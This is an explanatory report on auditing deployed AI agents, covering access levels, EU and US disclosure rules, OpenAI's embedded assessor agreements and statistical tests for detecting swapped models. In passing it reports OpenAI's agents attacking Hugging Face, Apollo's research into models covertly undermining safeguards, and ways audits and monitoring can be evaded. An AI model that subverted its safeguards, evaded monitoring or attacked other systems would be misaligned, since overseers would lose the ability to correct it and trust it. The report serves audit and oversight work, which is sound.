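# Auditing the weights and system prompts of deployed AI agents: what can be verified, and why open-source agents fall outside

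## What an agent audit examines, and with what access

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as searching a database, filling in a form or placing an order. It can chain these steps together with little human help. An audit of an agent is an independent check on the claims made about it by its *operator*, the person or company that runs it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the auditing of leading AI developers as third-party verification of their safety and security claims, and evaluation against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. This is much like a financial audit, in which an outsider reads confidential records and publishes a conclusion that other people can rely on.

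Auditors can judge evidence only against a definite claim. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) asks for a stated claim, a scope (the components the audit includes) and criteria for deciding whether the evidence supports the claim. Meeting these requirements takes more work for an agent than for an ordinary program, because an agent's behavior comes from several components working together, and different companies often control them.

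### The parts of a deployed agent

The *weights* are the numbers, often many billions, that determine how a model turns input into output. Training sets them, and they are then stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy and run. The *system prompt* is text containing the operator's standing instructions. It comes before the user's messages, and the user usually cannot see it. A bank's complaints agent and a retailer's sales assistant can run on the same weights, with different system prompts and tools.

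The *scaffold* is the software around the model: its tools, memory and permissions, and the loop that calls it. In each turn of the loop, the model proposes a step, the scaffold carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent from a plain prompt by this loop. It also divides the software into a "harness" and a "scaffold", but this report uses "scaffold" for both.

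*Phronix* (2026) explains that a model keeps no record between calls, so all it has from earlier calls is what the scaffold puts back into its prompt. If an agent appears to remember that a client dislikes risk, a note saying so is stored in the scaffold's memory, and an auditor who examines only the weights will not find it. The scaffold also determines which tools and documents are available to the model at each step.

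An audit also covers the *run-time settings*, the values that accompany each call, including the model version, a cap on the length of the answer and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. The model gives every candidate for the next word (strictly, the next word fragment) a score $z_i$, and the software then picks candidate $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. At a low $T$ the software nearly always picks the top candidate, and at a higher $T$ it picks less likely ones more often. The same question can therefore lead to a purchase one day and a refusal the next, even if no file has changed. An auditor who doesn't test at the live service's temperature is testing a somewhat different agent.

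### Who controls each part

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents using information that was public at the end of 2025. Only the frontier developers (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) and Chinese companies ran their own models. Most of the other operators built on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so they wrote prompts and scaffolds around weights they did not own.

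Control over an agent varies by product. OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffold of its ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it. For Breeze, a product of the business software company HubSpot, OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot supplies the scaffold and prompt templates, and the business customer fills in the templates and chooses which actions need approval. Staufer and colleagues call the deployed agent in such cases a "joint product" of the platform and the business customer. The platform cannot foresee every use of the agent, and the customer has no way to inspect the model. None of these companies has much control over outside tools either, and 20 of the 30 agents supported the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting such tools.

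It is therefore easy to audit one part and draw a conclusion about the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. A developer's safety tests on a bare model are an obvious candidate, because they say nothing about the prompt and the tools that an operator adds afterwards. Yet for most agents they are all that the public has. Staufer and colleagues found safety documentation specific to the agent for only four of the 30, and for 23 they found no information about third-party testing. (They searched public sources only, so some operators may have done tests that they did not publish.)

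### Four kinds of access

Much of the vocabulary for access comes from Casper and colleagues (2024), who sorted audits by what the auditor can access. With *black-box access*, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. A single conversation in which an agent sells shares against the client's instructions is enough to prove that a failure exists, but black-box access cannot prove that failures are absent, because no finite number of queries covers every possible input.

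*Grey-box access* adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it gives to each possible next word. A tester can then see how close the model came to complying with a request it refused, which black-box access doesn't show. *White-box access* lets the auditor inspect and run the weights and see the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, to test whether a harmful ability that the developer tried to remove comes back. *Outside-the-box access* covers documents, code, training information, logs and staff. For example, an auditor can use the developer's own test results to see which weaknesses the developer has already looked for and where new tests would add most.

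A developer can allow a white-box audit without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto" white-box access, in which the auditor sends analyses to the developer's servers and receives the results. Auditors can also work on the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do.

These categories come from an argument for giving auditors more access than they normally get. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most third-party assessments still relied on public information and publicly accessible products. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) also finds that outside researchers often have only black-box access, while a company's internal teams may see everything about the model. Even those teams can miss problems that users run into, and the paper concludes that nobody has complete visibility.

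The categories also fit agents imperfectly, because Casper and colleagues drew them up for AI systems in general. The system prompt is a deployment detail, so it falls under outside-the-box access, and an auditor could have full white-box access to the weights without knowing what the operator has told the agent to do. Other papers define the levels of access differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a guide to investigating AI incidents, uses "grey-box" to mean access to the system prompts, logs and records of tool use but not the weights. Companies that deploy somebody else's model usually have this kind of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) builds on Casper and colleagues but uses three levels, each of which pairs a degree of model access with an amount of information. Because "grey-box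 access" can mean different things, an audit report is clearer if it lists what the auditor saw.

### Regulated platforms, and an invented brokerage

How much an auditor sees depends heavily on whether anyone is required to grant access. This report uses *regulated platform* to mean a hosted service whose operator has legal duties that an authority or an appointed auditor can check. The term has no legal force of its own. It covers hosted AI services, large online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces, and financial services. The duties differ between these services, as do the legal powers to demand weights or prompts.

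FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, states in its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) that its existing rules are technologically neutral and continue to apply when a firm uses generative AI. For instance, a firm must have a reasonably designed system of supervision. FINRA also suggests, but does not require, that firms store prompts and outputs, record which model version they used and when, and track what their agents do. A firm that follows these suggestions will have much of what an auditor would ask for. FINRA also lists auditability as a risk of agents, because a long chain of steps can make an outcome hard to trace.

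Products of this kind appeared in 2026. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?*, the brokerage Public launched its agents on March 31 and Robinhood launched agentic trading on May 27. Public keeps every action inside its own authenticated brokerage environment, as Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* reports, whereas Robinhood treats the agents customers connect as third-party tools and says it does not control, supervise or audit them. The difference matters for audits because Robinhood, though a regulated firm, says it does not operate those agents. Seven members of Congress wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026, worried that this description could let platforms sidestep investor protections. The definition of a regulated platform therefore depends on who runs the agent, and excludes agents that people assemble and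 run themselves.

In this invented example, a brokerage hosts an agent that advises clients and places orders for them. The brokerage rents the model from a developer, which keeps the weights on its own servers. The brokerage writes the system prompt and builds the scaffold, which has tools for reading a client's holdings, looking up prices, searching a list of funds and placing an order. It earns more from selling its own funds than from selling other companies' funds, so it has a motive to steer clients towards its own. The brokerage makes five claims to an auditor.

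### Four questions that audits run together

The claims concern four different things: which files are running (*identity*), what the instructions say (*content*), what the agent does in tested situations (*conduct*), and what it would do in untested ones (*disposition*). They sound alike because each is a reason to trust the agent.

| The brokerage's claim | Question | Where the auditor would look |
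|---|---|---|
| 1. Clients are using the same model version and system prompt that we gave the auditor. | Identity | Deployment records, or technical proof from the servers |
| 2. The system prompt contains no instruction to favour our own funds. | Content | The full text of the prompt |
| 3. In 2,000 test conversations the agent placed no order without the client's confirmation. | Conduct | Test transcripts and the order log |
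| 4. In matched tests the agent recommended our funds no more often than equivalent outside funds. | Conduct | The same tests, run again by the auditor |
| 5. The agent will never put our revenue ahead of a client's interest. | Disposition | No single source settles it |

All the other claims depend on claim 1. If the developer has swapped the model since the tests, claims 3 and 4 describe an agent that clients no longer deal with. Even a swap that looks small on paper can matter. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) measured how models' behaviour varies from one situation to the next. On questions of capability, nearly all of the reliably measurable variation was common to the models, which largely found the same subjects hard, but on evaluations of agents' conduct, about 97% of it was specific to the individual model. Test results for one model are therefore a poor guide to how another will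 act as an agent.

Claim 2 can be true while claim 4 is false. Suppose the prompt never tells the agent to favour the brokerage's own funds, but the fund-search tool lists them first and the model tends to recommend whatever is listed first. The agent will then favour those funds anyway. Conversely, the prompt might contain an instruction to push the firm's funds that the model mostly ignores. Reading the prompt shows auditors what the operator asked for, which matters a great deal for blame, but they need tests to find out what clients get.

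Claim 3 is weaker than it sounds. If the agent fails each independent test with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ clean tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that a clean record still leaves plausible, roughly $3/n$. For 2,000 tests, that is about one in 667, so an agent that holds 50,000 conversations a day could pass every test and still place about 75 unconfirmed orders daily. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives a similar bound for AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests: for a type of harm with a base rate of one in 10,000, a laboratory with a clean result may claim only that the failure rate is below one in 174. The paper recommends that the laboratory publish this number instead of reporting that it observed no harmful outputs.

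Even this bound assumes that real conversations resemble the test conversations. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that behavioural tests can find failures and can bound how often they occur within the tested regime, but do not measure behaviour outside it. Claim 5 is only about situations outside that regime, which include market crashes, clients who lie about their age, corrupted price feeds and anything else the test designers did not think of.

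*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) compares testing an agent with testing a car. A few tests are enough to tell whether a car is safe to drive because it will behave in much the same way on the next road. Testers cannot assume this of a language-model agent, because rewording a request can be enough to change the result. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* distinguishes a model that refuses particular phrasings from one that avoids the harm however the request is worded. To tell them apart, testers have to vary the wording and try new kinds of attack.

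Auditors can't rely on the agent's own account of its behaviour either. *Strangers to Themselves* found that when models had only a description of a situation, their statements about their own behaviour had almost no correlation with what they did (r = 0.04). Elsewhere in the study, other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24). If the brokerage's agent tells the auditor that it always puts clients first, that is very weak evidence that it does.

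The auditor can still send claim 5 back and ask the brokerage to specify which conflicts of interest it means, in what kinds of market and with what kinds of client, and how often a lapse would be tolerable. The revised claim would be about conduct and narrower than "never", so the auditor could begin to test it.

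## Which rules let an auditor see weights and system prompts

An auditor hired by the brokerage has no legal power to demand anything and sees only what its contract allows. Some public authorities can order a company to hand over documents or open its systems, and can fine it for refusing, but such an order only works against a company that holds the material. The brokerage has the system prompt, the scaffold and the order logs, while the developer has the weights, so a financial supervisor with full power over the brokerage could still fail to get the weights.

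### The EU's power over model developers

The EU's AI Act (2024) provides the most direct legal route to a model. The route applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning companies that develop models with many possible uses and put them on the EU market. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand a provider's technical documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. Some open-source models are exempt from part of the documentation duty. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough, or to investigate the dangers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as carrying "systemic risk". The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, so an outside auditor can use this route, but only on the Commission's behalf.

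Article 92 allows access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets other software send inputs to a model and receive its outputs, so on its own it usually gives black-box access. The Article doesn't mention weights. "Further appropriate technical means" looks broad enough to include inspecting them, but a developer could reply that the AI Office can answer its question with less access, and the Commission must give the purpose and reasons for each request. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

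The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Before then, it relied on companies to offer access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI volunteered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to access. A Commission spokesperson avoided saying whether it had asked for access to Mythos. The Commission also had not decided which of its bodies would use OpenAI's model or explained how they would secure it. Security matters even more for weights, because a regulator's copy is another that someone could steal. Public reporting does not make clear whether the Commission has since used Article 92 to compel access to any model.

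Article 92 is also of little use for obtaining an operator's system prompt, because it concerns the model, and the brokerage writes its prompt after the developer has finished with the model. If one company builds both the model and the system, Article 75 gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority (a product-safety regulator) over the whole system, which would let it ask about the prompt and the scaffold as well. This applies to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent but not to the brokerage's agent.

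### High-risk systems and very large platforms

Under Article 74, providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk must give national authorities full access to the documentation and to the data used in training and testing. An authority can also get the source code, but only if it needs the code to judge whether the system complies and has exhausted tests based on the documents and data or found them insufficient. Weights are hard to classify as source code, because nobody wrote them as code. System prompts more clearly belong in the documentation, because they are among the design choices it ought to explain. Under Article 21, providers must also give an authority access to the system's automatic logs if it gives reasons for its request, as far as the providers control those logs.

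These powers have limited application so far because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Even after those dates, the duties probably won't apply to the brokerage, because the only financial uses on the Act's list are judging people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, not recommending funds or placing orders.

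The Digital Services Act (2022) already requires audits of the few online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 makes each of them pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor may not have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months, may not accept a fee that depends on the result, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years running. The platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024.

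The Commission has separate powers under the same Act. It can inspect a platform's premises and require explanations of its algorithms and IT systems (Article 69), and it can order access to databases and algorithms (Article 72). If a platform runs an assistant whose system prompt steers what people see, that prompt is part of how the algorithm works, and the platform probably has no ground for withholding it. Whether the Commission could obtain the weights is less certain, particularly where another company owns them. In January 2025 the Commission used these powers to demand internal documents about the recommendation system of the social network X and access to some of its technical interfaces. A year later it began applying them to a chatbot, when it opened an investigation into X's use of Grok.

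### What a financial supervisor can get from the brokerage

The brokerage is not a platform of that kind, but if it operates in the EU, it may fall under the rules on algorithmic trading. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, defines this as trading in which a computer decides details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human involvement. If clients confirm every order, as stated in claim 3, the brokerage can argue that a human is involved. This argument is weaker if the agent chooses the fund, amount and timing, and the client only approves the order.

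Where the rules apply, Article 17 of MiFID II lets the national supervisor ask the firm at any time for information about its algorithmic trading and the systems behind it, including the trading strategies, the limits on the system, the main controls and the details of testing. A supervisor could hardly understand a language-model agent's strategy without its system prompt, so the prompt falls within this power.

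Delegated Regulation 2017/589 sets out the testing and record-keeping duties in more detail. Before a firm deploys or substantially updates a trading system, it must test that the system does not behave in unintended ways and still works in stressed markets. It must keep the test environment separate from live trading. For each material change to the software, it must record who made the change and when, who approved it, and what was changed. Once a year the firm must validate its systems, with stress tests that include one at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.

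If the brokerage treats its system prompt as part of the software, the change records would show an auditor who added a sentence about the firm's own funds and who approved it. The stress tests help less because they were designed for fast, conventional trading programs, and an agent can handle double the traffic while giving biased advice.

Under the same regulation, a firm remains fully responsible for software it procures from others and must have enough knowledge and documentation to comply. A supervisor can therefore ask the brokerage how it vetted the rented model. But the supervisor can't get the weights from the brokerage, which doesn't have them, and the brokerage's duty to hold documentation doesn't oblige the developer to supply the weights.

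American rules have much the same limit. Under Rule 8210, FINRA can inspect and copy records in a member firm's possession, custody or control. That includes the prompt, the scaffold's code and the logs, which the brokerage holds, but it includes the weights on the developer's servers only if the rental contract gives the brokerage some control over them. A brokerage that wants an auditor to see more has to negotiate that access before signing the contract.

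### The United States government as a customer

The clearest American rule about system prompts comes from government purchasing. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The White House Office of Management and Budget followed it in December 2025 with memorandum M-26-04, which requires the large language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful about facts and ideologically neutral. Agencies may ask a vendor for its system prompts as evidence, but the memorandum discourages them from requiring vendors to disclose model weights and similarly sensitive technical data.

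The definition of neutrality helps explain the interest in prompts. Under the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), developers may not intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them. A slanted instruction in a hidden system prompt is an obvious way to break that rule, and it is far easier to find by reading the prompt than by examining the weights.

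The Department of Energy's letter, which took effect on 8 May 2026, shows how an agency turns the memorandum into contract terms. Vendors must supply basic documentation for every language model the department buys, give notice of model updates and support independent testing. One suggested test uses pairs of prompts to look for bias. For riskier uses, the department also asks what the developer did before and after training, how it evaluated the model and what third parties have changed, which matters when a reseller has added its own prompt and tools to another company's model. Contractors must also keep audit logs. The contract clause covers subcontractors at every tier, and a vendor that fails to comply can lose the contract.

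But the government has these powers as a buyer, so a vendor that doesn't want to show its prompts can decline to sell to it. The documents a vendor provides go to the agency, with no promise that the public will see them. The letter also doesn't cover national security systems or, for now, the management and operating contracts under which private organisations run most of the department's laboratories. It gives nobody a right to inspect the brokerage's agent, even if that agent uses the same model that the department bought.

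### State proposals and the White House accord

Two California bills deal with the auditors themselves. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. These measures could make audits more trustworthy, but neither version would give an auditor the right to demand weights or prompts from an unwilling company.

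Lawsuits may also give access to prompts or logs, because each side in an American civil case can demand relevant records from the other. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's claim that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". The court can keep any records confidential, though, and they would concern past events, so litigation is a poor substitute for a regular audit.

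At the federal level, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It commits them to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court, but it appears to have had some effect, since OpenAI cited it two months later when it let in outside assessors.

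### What voluntary audits aim for

When no law sets how deep an audit must go, two audits with the same name can differ enormously. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's word and examines the whole company. At the fourth level, the auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company.

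AAL-1 reflects the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for leading AI developers generally. They want the companies with the most advanced models to reach AAL-2 soon, which requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of the company's risks. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An auditor therefore cannot currently rule out that a determined company has shown it the wrong files.

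Brundage and colleagues also make recommendations to protect the auditor's independence. Auditors should disclose their financial relationships with the company, and standard terms should stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Staff who move between auditor and company would face a cooling-off period. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. If the public gets only a redacted report, the board and in some cases a regulator should get the full one. These recommendations aren't binding, but they give a reasonable standard for judging the agreements OpenAI made later in the year.

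### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this kind of access because outsiders used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such a test could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

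OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, sends six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They ask whether training rewards a model for undermining its safeguards, whether tests can provoke it to do so, whether it has done so inside OpenAI, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR, a nonprofit that measures dangerous abilities in AI models, looks for misconduct in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, reviews the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation. Goodfire analyses the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

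According to ITPro, OpenAI said it would share resources such as model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessor needs. This is considerably more than an ordinary customer sees. Access to a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved during training, can mean different things. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can send queries to checkpoints and read reasoning traces and rewards from training runs. That is much better than black-box access to a finished product, but it is not unrestricted access to the weights. Goodfire's work on model internals comes closer to white-box access.

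The announced tasks concern models in training and in use inside OpenAI. They do not include checking the system prompts of agents that other companies have built. If the published reports cover the version the brokerage rents, its auditor could learn something from them about the underlying model, but nothing about the instructions the brokerage added.

### The dispute over independence and publication

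Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, supplies the devices and approves each member of Transluce's team. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions.

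Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board and has authority over the company, gets the complete report. If Transluce found serious deception in an internal model, it could therefore tell the committee but not the public.

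Apollo's agreement also restricts how it can use what employees tell it. Under the terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a month, and Apollo had no records to confirm it, Apollo would need OpenAI's attestation before publishing the fact. The rule is reasonable because a casual remark can be wrong, but it also gives OpenAI a say over some of the most awkward evidence. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to attest, and OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

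These rights improve on some earlier arrangements. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before publication. A right to request redactions is narrower than a right to approve the whole text. If an assessor can describe what it was refused, readers can also judge how much to discount its conclusions.

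Critics said the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. The report, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, accused the company of quietly walking back the September promise. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

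Mother Jones objected that an investigation isn't truly independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors examine. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, which OpenAI contests.) The magazine also said the earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack had too little time. Three outside researchers had six days on site in total, and faced so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Four months is a clear improvement, but more time doesn't help with records that an assessor isn't allowed to open.

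Money is a smaller problem for at least two of the four than in a normal commercial audit. Transluce is unpaid. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Goodfire's position is less clear. Thezvi thinks its role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. All four also depend on OpenAI's goodwill for any later assessment, and rules about fees would not change that.

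The assessors joined the dispute in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI took the entire scope of the assessment to be one part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, including transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell how far Apollo's access extends.

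The disagreement matters because one of the four claims Apollo has to judge is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Records of a single training run, however complete, can't establish this, because internal use happens outside that run. If Meinke's description is right, Apollo will have to narrow the claim or leave it unresolved. Nightingale also predicts, according to Infobae, that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work would then be the most valuable term in the agreement.

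The table compares the routes above. "Compellable" means an authority can order disclosure under threat of a penalty, and "requestable" means someone may ask but the company can refuse or withdraw from the contract. An asterisk marks a reading that the legal text permits but does not state explicitly.

| Regime, and who must disclose | Weights | System prompt | Scaffold | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
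| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92: model developer | Compellable* | Not covered if another company wrote it | Not covered if another company built it | Compellable* |
| AI Act, Articles 21 and 74: provider of a high-risk system, once the duties apply | Compellable* | Compellable* | Compellable, with source code as a last resort | Compellable |
| Digital Services Act: very large platform | Compellable* | Compellable* | Compellable | Compellable |
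| MiFID II algorithmic trading rules: investment firm | Not covered if the developer keeps them | Compellable* | Compellable | Compellable |
| FINRA Rule 8210: US brokerage | Not covered if the developer keeps them | Compellable* | Compellable* | Compellable |
| M-26-04: vendor to a US federal agency | Not covered; agencies should avoid compelling disclosure | Requestable | Requestable | Requestable |
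| California SB 813 and AB 1405, 2025 texts | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| White House accord and OpenAI's assessor agreements | Requestable | Requestable | Requestable | Requestable |

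## Testing from outside which model is answering

An auditor with no legal powers and only a customer's account can still test part of the brokerage's first claim, that clients are using the model version it gave the auditor. The auditor sends questions to the live service and compares its answers with those of a *reference model*, a trusted copy of the model the service is supposed to use. The two models may differ for ordinary commercial reasons. A company that hosts a model can save money by *quantising* it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. This reduces the memory the model needs but changes its answers slightly. The company could also train the model further, add a hidden system prompt or serve a cheaper model under the same name.

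Temperature makes a model's answers to the same prompt vary, so two different answers don't prove that the model was swapped. The auditor has to compare *output distributions*, the probability of each possible answer to a prompt, and can estimate them only by collecting many answers.

### A hypothesis test, and two ways to get it wrong

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) treat this as a standard statistics problem in *Model Equality Testing*. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the reference model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $Q(y \mid x)$ be the same probability for the live service. The null hypothesis is that $P = Q$ on every prompt in the test, and the alternative is that they differ on at least one.

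Two samples from the same distribution will differ by chance, so the auditor can make two kinds of mistake. A *false alarm* is a verdict that the service differs when it doesn't, and a *miss* is a failure to notice a real difference. The auditor chooses the false-alarm rate in advance, usually 5% or 1%. At 5%, an auditor who tests 100 services that run the stated model will wrongly flag about five. The *power* of the test is the probability that it detects a real difference. Power depends on the number of answers and the size of the difference, so a test that nearly always detects a swapped model may almost never detect a lightly compressed one.

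### Measuring the difference between two samples

In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a 100-character snippet of Wikipedia in one of five languages. They sampled an average of ten answers per prompt from each source at temperature 1, with a limit of 50 *tokens* (words or word fragments) per answer.

The next step needs a *kernel*, a function $k$ that scores how similar two answers to the same prompt are. The test compares the average similarity within each source with the average similarity across the two sources. If $y$ and $y'$ are independent answers from the reference model, and $z$ and $z'$ are independent answers from the service, the squared *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is

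$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(y,y')] + E[k(z,z')] - 2\,E[k(y,z)].$$

If the two distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

Suppose the auditor asks a question that can only be answered "yes" or "no", each a single token. The reference model answers "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3, while the service answers "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4. An exact-match kernel scores 1 if two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. Two answers from the reference model match with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, and two from the service match with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. One answer from each matches with probability $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.54$. The squared discrepancy is therefore $0.58 + 0.52 - 2 \times 0.54 = 0.02$.

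An auditor doesn't know these probabilities and has to estimate the discrepancy from samples. Suppose 100 answers from one source split 70–30 and 100 from the other split 60–40. A *permutation test* checks whether chance alone could explain the gap. The auditor pools the 200 answers, shuffles them, divides them into two groups of 100 and recomputes the discrepancy. Shuffling breaks any link between an answer and its source, so repeating this many times shows how large the discrepancy tends to be when the sources don't differ. The *p-value* is the share of shuffles that give a discrepancy at least as large as the one observed.

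Here the p-value is about 0.18, well above 0.05, so the auditor can't reject the null hypothesis, even though the two sources in the example do differ. To detect the difference four times out of five, the auditor would need nearly 400 answers from each source. Using many prompts helps, because small differences on each of them add up.

The choice of kernel matters more when answers are long. Two 50-token answers are rarely identical even if they come from the same model, so an exact-match kernel would score almost every pair as zero. Gao and colleagues got better results with a Hamming-distance kernel, which counts the positions where two answers have the same token. This kernel can in principle miss some differences, but it needs far fewer samples.

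With this kernel, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed models and models with *watermarked* output, to which the host has added a hidden statistical pattern. It had much less power against models stored in a 16-bit format, which differ very little from the originals.

The 77.4% figure is too optimistic for most outside audits because it comes from comparing tokens. Commercial services often return only text, so the auditor has to compare characters instead, which made the test weaker. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, the test's power was 100% against a 4-bit version, 32% against a watermarked version and only 7% against an 8-bit version. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the 8-bit version would pass 93% of the time and the genuine model 95% of the time, so an auditor learns almost nothing from a pass about whether the host is using 8-bit compression.

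Whole-model swaps are easier to catch. Even when comparing characters, Gao and colleagues detected every swap between unrelated models and about three-quarters of the swaps between some closely related Llama models. They could also detect further training on only 1,000 examples. Extra training on computer code changed how the model continued Wikipedia articles, so an auditor can notice further training without guessing its subject.

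### Eleven of 31 services in summer 2024

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 *endpoints*, each an address at which a company serves one model. Nine companies ran the endpoints, and each endpoint served one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. The team lowered the false-alarm rate to 1% and accepted an endpoint if it matched either the full-precision weights or the 16-bit version. They repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint only if at least half of the tests rejected it. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

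Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed on every set of prompts, while Azure's, Deepinfra's and Together's passed on all of them. (One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together, and the paper states that the company did not know about the work before publication.) Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was, though this doesn't mean that Perplexity had swapped in another model. Only two of the nine companies disclosed doing anything that would alter the outputs.

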